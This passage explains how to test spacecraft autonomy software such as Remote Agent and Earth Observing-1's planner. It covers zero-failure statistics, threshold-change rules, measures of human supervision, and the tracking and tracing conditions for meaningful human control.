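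This deadlock required very unlikely timing. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that it had not appeared in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Two years earlier, the researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of the code with a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. This method can find failures that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger, but only in the parts that someone has modelled. Their model covered a subset of one component and took about 12 person-weeks to build.

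The mission could disable Remote Agent with a single command, from the ground or from onboard fault protection. Engineers soon wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday.

The flight test also included four simulated failures. In one, testers simulated a failed sensor, and Remote Agent correctly attributed the problem to the sensor rather than to the device it was measuring. Simulating failures during a flight tests the software on the spacecraft's own computer, but the testers still choose what goes wrong.

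### What a test without errors proves

If an error does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this "rule of three" and advises asking how thorough the search was and how long it lasted. The standard formula for the margin of error is not useful here because it gives zero when there are no errors.

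#### No false alerts in 90 days

If false alerts occur independently at a constant average rate of one every 30 days, the chance of seeing none in 90 days is e<sup>−90/30</sup>, or 5 percent. A 90-day test with no false alerts therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about one every 30 days. This also assumes that the team would have recognised every false alert and that test conditions match those in later use.

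*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. For the same 90 days, the upper limit on the false alert rate is one every 56 days at 80 percent confidence, or one every 20 days at 99 percent.

Before clearing a new software version for flight, the Earth Observing-1 team required it to run without an identified failure for one simulated year on ordinary computers and for one week on the flight testbeds. Statistically, a clean year could still be consistent with up to one failure every four months, and a clean week with up to one every 2.3 days. The testbeds were the most realistic test but gave the weakest limit on the failure rate because they could not run faster than real time.

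Remote Agent ran on the testbed for 300 hours without a deadlock, but that result was still consistent with a rate of up to one every 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would have been 18 percent. The testing had therefore not ruled out the failure, though it came as a surprise.

#### Recall of at least 95 percent

To show with 95 percent confidence that its recall is at least 95 percent, a detector must find 59 out of 59 faults. A detector with a recall of exactly 95 percent would do this with a probability of only 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8 percent. If the detector misses one fault, it must find 92 out of 93. Deep Space 1's team would have needed 59 out of 59 detections for its tone-detection target.

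The test events must be independent and represent the faults expected in flight. Simulating the same battery overheating 59 times is closer to running one test than 59. If one real fault occurs each month, collecting the 59 needed would take almost five years.

A good detector can easily fail this test. One with a true recall of 98 percent has only a 30 percent chance of finding all 59 events. The team should therefore decide beforehand how many events to use and how many misses to allow. If it keeps adding events until the result looks good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

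#### No events in 1,000 unsent records

Suppose a spacecraft keeps 100,000 records that its software classified as uninteresting. The team downloads 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds no events. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent, so the software could have missed up to 300 events among the 100,000 records. If it correctly reported 200 events, its recall could be as low as 200 ÷ 500, or 40 percent.

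*Missing data as data* applies the same rule to a survey in which nobody reports a burglary, and notes that the rule depends on truthful reports. For unsent records, the rule depends on reviewers recognising every event. If they recognise only 80 percent, the limit on missed events rises to 375.

Reducing the limit to 30 would require a sample of 10,000 records. At one megabyte each, even 1,000 records would fill almost three contacts on a mission that returns 360 megabytes per contact. A team can find misses faster by also checking records that scored just below the threshold, but it must analyse these separately because the rule applies only to the random sample.

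### Why results from tests may not last

Simulated faults are often easier to detect than real ones. Testers tend to insert one fault at a time, give it a clear start and make it large enough to matter. A real fault may grow over months, come and go, or damage the sensor that should reveal it. If the people who wrote the detector also choose the faults, they will probably choose kinds they have already considered. Flaws in published benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it is.

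Real faults are better evidence, but they are rare. If a mission has had two faults and its software found both, the observed recall is 100 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the true recall could still be as low as 22 percent, because a detector with that recall would find both faults 5 percent of the time. Combining results from similar spacecraft gives a larger sample, but it is useful only if their faults and sensors are alike.

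Error rates also change as hardware ages or the environment changes. The table shows the effect on the invented daily health score used earlier to compare thresholds. The score averages 0 on normal days and 3 on days with a fault, and the threshold is 3.

| Change since the test | Normal days with a false alert | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 50% |
| Sensor noise grows by 20 percent | 0.62% | 50% |
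| All scores drift up by 0.5 | 0.62% | 69% |
| All scores drift down by 0.5 | 0.02% | 31% |

A downward drift is the most deceptive change, because the team sees fewer false alerts and may think the detector has improved. A new environment can cause the same drift in healthy equipment, as when Deep Space 1 cooled as it moved away from the Sun. The earlier test results then no longer apply, so the team needs new replays and a new sample of unsent data.

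### Rules for changing a threshold

After investigating three false alerts, a team will be tempted to raise the threshold at once. The following rules make it harder to do so without considering which faults the higher threshold would miss.

1. Decide in advance what would justify a change. If a detector normally produces one false alert every 30 days, there is only a 2 percent chance of four or more in that time without a change in the rate.
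2. Replay recorded data at both settings, including every known real fault. Count the alerts that the new setting would add or remove.
3. Change one setting at a time, so that the team can attribute any difference to it.
4. Ask someone other than the person proposing the change to approve it.
5. Set a review date, and state what result would make the team return to the earlier setting.
6. Keep the earlier setting on board, and test the command that restores it.

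The record should contain enough information for someone who joins the team later to understand the decision.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Setting | Battery health threshold raised from 3.0 to 3.6 |
| Reason | Sensor noise has grown by 20 percent |
| Expected benefit | False alerts fall from 0.62 to 0.13 percent of normal days |
| Expected harm | Recall falls from 50 to 31 percent |
| Approved by | Power engineer and mission manager |
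| Takes effect on the spacecraft | 6 June, 09:00 |
| Return to 3.0 if | A routine data check finds a fault that scored between 3.0 and 3.6 |

The time of the change matters because alerts already on their way to Earth were raised at the old threshold. In this example, averaging several readings may be better than raising the threshold, because it could reduce the noise with less effect on recall if the fault lasts long enough.

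Returning to an earlier setting does not always restore the earlier performance. On a sensor that has become noisier, a threshold of 3.0 produces almost five times as many false alerts as it did in the original test.

If a team removes a rule, it should record what hazard the rule was meant to prevent and what prevents it now. After the failed download in July 2004, the Earth Observing-1 team removed its voltage and current rule because the satellite had no valid readings to check before switching on.

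### Testing the human part

Testing the software reveals little about how well people will supervise it, and measures of supervision are less developed. The US Department of Defense says in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that its models and measures of how people work with autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. A space mission can start with four direct questions.

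| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do reviews finish in time? | Hours between the decision and the last useful command time |
| Do people judge alerts correctly? | Share of planted false alerts they reject and planted real ones they accept |
| Can they obtain the evidence? | Share of data requests answered before the decision is due |
| Does their decision change what happens? | Difference in the outcome after approval and after rejection |

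The response-time calculation for each fault gives the latest time at which a command would still be useful. The team should count the reviews that miss this deadline as well as averaging the length of all reviews. For example, if the deadline is 125 hours away and five reviews take 20, 30, 40, 50 and 160 hours, the average is 60 hours, but one of the five reviews is too late.

Planted alerts are messages that testers insert without telling the reviewers which ones are tests. Half might report simulated faults and half might be false alarms. They should arrive through the usual software and screens. Testers also have to prepare the stored data that reviewers may request, since a planted alert without data would be easy to recognise as a test.

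The test must not endanger the spacecraft. A coordinator who knows which alerts are planted should stop any resulting command before it reaches the transmitter, and a real alert should end the exercise immediately. Afterwards, the team should remove the planted alerts from its operating statistics and from any data used to train the detector.

Planting too many alerts changes the behaviour under test, because reviewers who see one a day may pay closer attention than they would with one a month. Planting fewer makes the result less certain. If reviewers correctly reject all ten false alerts in a test, their true rejection rate could still be as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence.

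Observers can test whether evidence is available by recording what reviewers asked for, when it arrived and whether it came from an independent source. A review does not pass if it ended on time because the requested data never arrived.

Testers can use a simulator to check whether a person's decision changes what the spacecraft does. They present the same alert twice, approve the proposed action once and reject it once, and compare the results. The results may be the same if the software acts before the answer arrives or ignores a rejection.

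Human intervention can also have unintended effects. In January 2005, Earth Observing-1's operators switched its transceiver on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planning software compared that state with its schedule, found a conflict and deleted the next contact. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but the software did not restore the contact.

Interviews can show what these measures miss, such as whether reviewers felt free to reject a recommendation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measurements of their behaviour in partly automated cars. Space teams could also combine the two, since people may feel in control even when their decisions have no effect.

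### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose three teams each review 100 actions that their software proposes, and each approves 95.

| | Sound actions approved | Sound actions rejected | Unsound actions approved | Unsound actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful review | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Good software, careless review | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Poor software, careless review | 67 | 3 | 28 | 2 |

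The approval rate alone cannot distinguish these teams, so a high rate proves neither good automation nor careless review. The second team's reviewers only do harm, because they approve every unsound action and block five sound ones. Telling the teams apart requires knowing which actions were sound, and testers already know this for alerts they have planted.

A low approval rate is just as ambiguous. The software may be poor, reviewers may distrust good software, or the mission may have them review only the difficult cases.

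### Conditions for meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked what these measures should show. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states wanted people to keep control of decisions to use force but had no detailed account of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

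The first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. One example of the problem is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its usual pictures but would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

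The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helped design or use the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for what it does. The same person must meet both requirements, so the condition is not met if programmers know the system's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

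On this account, a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A person can have meaningful control from far away, or through a decision made much earlier.

Several objections concern what the conditions leave open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system should track or how reliably it should track them. *Meaningful human control* (2021) called the conditions high-level requirements that did not yet describe the system properties needed to meet them. A system can also meet both conditions while pursuing a bad goal. On this account, control is necessary for acceptable behaviour but does not guarantee it.

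Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, which may differ from the reasons that motivate them. But if a reason applies equally to everyone, a system that responds to it is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot establish who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to a role. For example, a flight director has duties to the mission that a visitor to the control room does not. This reply works only where someone clearly holds the relevant role.

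*Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the word "control" contentious for weapons that act at high speed, and explores how people might command them through directives written before deployment. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracking and tracing to research by replacing moral reasons with scientific standards, and treats control as a matter of degree. This version suits science alerts, where the main question is often whether the software selects evidence by standards that scientists would accept.

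### A decision approved months earlier

Suppose in January a team permits a distant probe to photograph any jets of gas its software detects on a comet. Each observation may use up to 1 kilogram of fuel, from a reserve of 40 kilograms. In May a leak reduces the reserve to 12 kilograms, of which the probe needs 10 for a flyby the following year. In September it detects three jets and uses 1 kilogram on each. Each observation is within the permission, but the third leaves only 9 kilograms, too little for the flyby.

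Some critics of autonomous weapons say that a person must decide shortly before each attack. By that standard, nobody would control the September observations. The standard is more persuasive for attacks on people than for photographs of a comet. Applying it here would mean missing every jet that fades before a reply can arrive from Earth.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows approval in January, but the permission fails their tracking condition because the team allowed the observations on the basis that there was plenty of fuel, and the software behaved the same way when the fuel was gone. A rule that allowed an observation only while at least 11 kilograms remained would have permitted the first two and stopped the third. Engineers can test for this failure before launch by changing the fuel level in a simulator and checking whether the software's decision changes.

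Baum and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, whose actions can each be defensible alone but not when taken together. They propose that, before the system starts, people set its purposes, its limits and the conditions for asking a human, then later inspect the results and revise the instructions. The probe's permission could limit total fuel use and require a new approval after any leak.

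The tracing condition, that someone both understands the software and is responsible for it, can also fail. Suppose the engineer who knew how often the detector mistakes sunlit dust for a jet left in June, and the manager who signed the permission believed such mistakes were rare. By September, nobody meets the condition. The mission could prevent this by naming a responsible person, briefing each successor and letting the permission expire unless someone renews it. It could test the responsible person's understanding by asking what the software would do in ten planted cases and comparing the answers with the simulator's results.

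Baum and colleagues argue that people who set such terms in advance remain answerable whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Nobody could have foreseen the leak in January, so the manager would not necessarily deserve blame for it in September, but would still owe an explanation. For example, colleagues could fairly ask why the permission set no minimum fuel reserve.
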